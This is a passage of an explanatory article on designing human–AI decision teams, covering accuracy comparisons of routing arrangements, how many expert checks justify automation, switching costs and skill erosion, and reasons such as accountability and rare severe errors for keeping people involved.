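People did better than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. The researchers used this pattern to predict how well five arrangements would do, then tested those arrangements on new participants. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The table shows four of these results and the accuracy of the AI working alone.

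| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People always decide, with the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimates | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its estimates | 74.9% |

In a 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues used the same measurements to estimate what a better AI would change. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search was right 86.4% of the time alone, while people who made every decision with its advice would be right only 83.0% of the time. The best arrangement would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. Its gain over the AI alone fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4, which may not be worth the people's time.

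This estimate assumes that people would respond to the new AI's confidence levels as they did to the old one's. If they trust the new AI more, or stop checking facts themselves, the designer has to measure their responses again. The AI may also be better than its score suggests, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

Showing people the AI's estimates on the statements they handled added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) similarly concluded from an experiment with radiologists that the best design would give most cases either to the AI or to an unaided radiologist, unless radiologists could learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own information correctly. But the router that Sun and colleagues trained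 on chest X-rays gained most from radiologists who saw the AI's suggestion. A designer should therefore measure the person alone, the AI alone and the person with the AI's advice.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) treats automation as a matter of degree and argues that near-perfect AI accuracy is disproportionately expensive. It may be cheaper to build a less accurate AI and pay people to handle what it can't do. To compare the options, a firm has to know what each further gain in accuracy would cost.

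### How much checking is enough, and when to switch

Before an organisation lets an AI's answers go out unchecked, it needs to know how good they are. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats this as a statistical problem and works out how many expert evaluations are needed to automate as much as possible while meeting human experts' quality standards. As a rough guide, if experts check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, the organisation can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. For an error rate below 0.1%, they would need to check about 3,000 and find no errors.

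Conditions can also change after a team has chosen. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework in which people and AI agents delegate tasks to each other and adapt as circumstances change. The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork* lists possible reasons to reassign a task, including worse performance, going over budget and a result that fails a check. If an action can't be undone, the system stops it or refers the problem to a person.

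The framework's central rule is to delegate a task only if someone can verify the result, and otherwise to split the task into parts that are easier to check. To follow this rule, a designer has to measure how reliably people can verify each kind of result and how much effort that takes. The framework is a proposal, so a team would still have to test whether following it improves the work.

Switching has costs too, and today's arrangement affects what people will be able to do later. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, combines these considerations. A team should switch if

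Δ + γL > κ,

where Δ is the immediate gain, L is the later gain or loss from effects such as changes in skill, γ is the weight given to the future, and κ is the cost of switching. A hospital might therefore let junior doctors read some scans without AI even if they make more mistakes at first, because they may later become better at catching the AI's errors.

The later effects are the hardest to measure. Heydari cites a field experiment in which students with ordinary access to GPT-4 did better while they had it, but did worse than a control group after it was removed. A tutoring version of the same model largely prevented this. A designer needs a comparison group to find out what people would have learned without the AI, because taking it away only shows what they can do now.

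A designer should also track the team's actual performance, as well as its lead over unaided people. In Heydari's example, the team's score falls from 90 to 85 while the unaided person's falls from 80 to 70. The benefit of AI seems to grow from 10 points to 15, even though the team is doing worse.

### Reasons to keep a person involved anyway

Even if an AI is more accurate alone, an organisation may want a person to be accountable for its decisions. A patient can ask a doctor to justify a diagnosis, and a regulator can punish negligence. But this accountability means little if the person can't influence the decisions. The Decoder reports that the DeepMind paper warns of a "moral crumple zone", in which people have no real control over the outcome and are there to take the blame. A doctor who has to sign hundreds of AI reports a day could end up in this position. It may be fairer to hold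 responsible the manager who chose the AI and decides how often to audit it.

A person may also prevent rare but severe errors, which can't be seen in an average error rate. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, give this as a reason to keep people involved in high-risk work even when the AI is better on average. In the earlier example, the monitor made an AI with a 4% error rate less accurate. Ignoring the time monitoring takes, the monitor would still be worth having if the errors removed were at least 1.5 times as serious as those added. If the AI's error rate were 1%, the errors removed would have to be about six times as serious as those added.

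People are bad at watching for rare errors, and paying them to do it becomes more expensive as the AI improves. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem. Suppose a check takes $1 worth of a worker's effort and always reveals an error if there is one. If the AI is wrong once in 100 cases, the worker needs a bonus of more than $100 per error found to make checking worthwhile. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the bonus has to exceed $1,000. Afroogh and colleagues recommend strict human oversight for simple, high-risk tasks such as dispensing medication, but errors in those tasks may be too rare to hold anyone's attention.

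Another reason to switch is to maintain people's skills in case the AI fails or becomes unavailable. According to The Decoder, the DeepMind paper suggests occasionally giving people tasks that the AI could do. The evidence that AI erodes skills is still limited, and in medicine, practising on real cases could harm patients. A hospital could reduce that risk by having doctors practise on old scans, or by letting the AI check their work before anyone acts on it.

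People may also want to take part. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people's preferences about delegating to AI agents reflected how much they valued doing the activity themselves, as well as trust and financial benefit. Valuing the activity is a good reason to let someone plan their own holiday, but a doctor's enjoyment of reading scans is a poor reason to give a patient a less accurate diagnosis.
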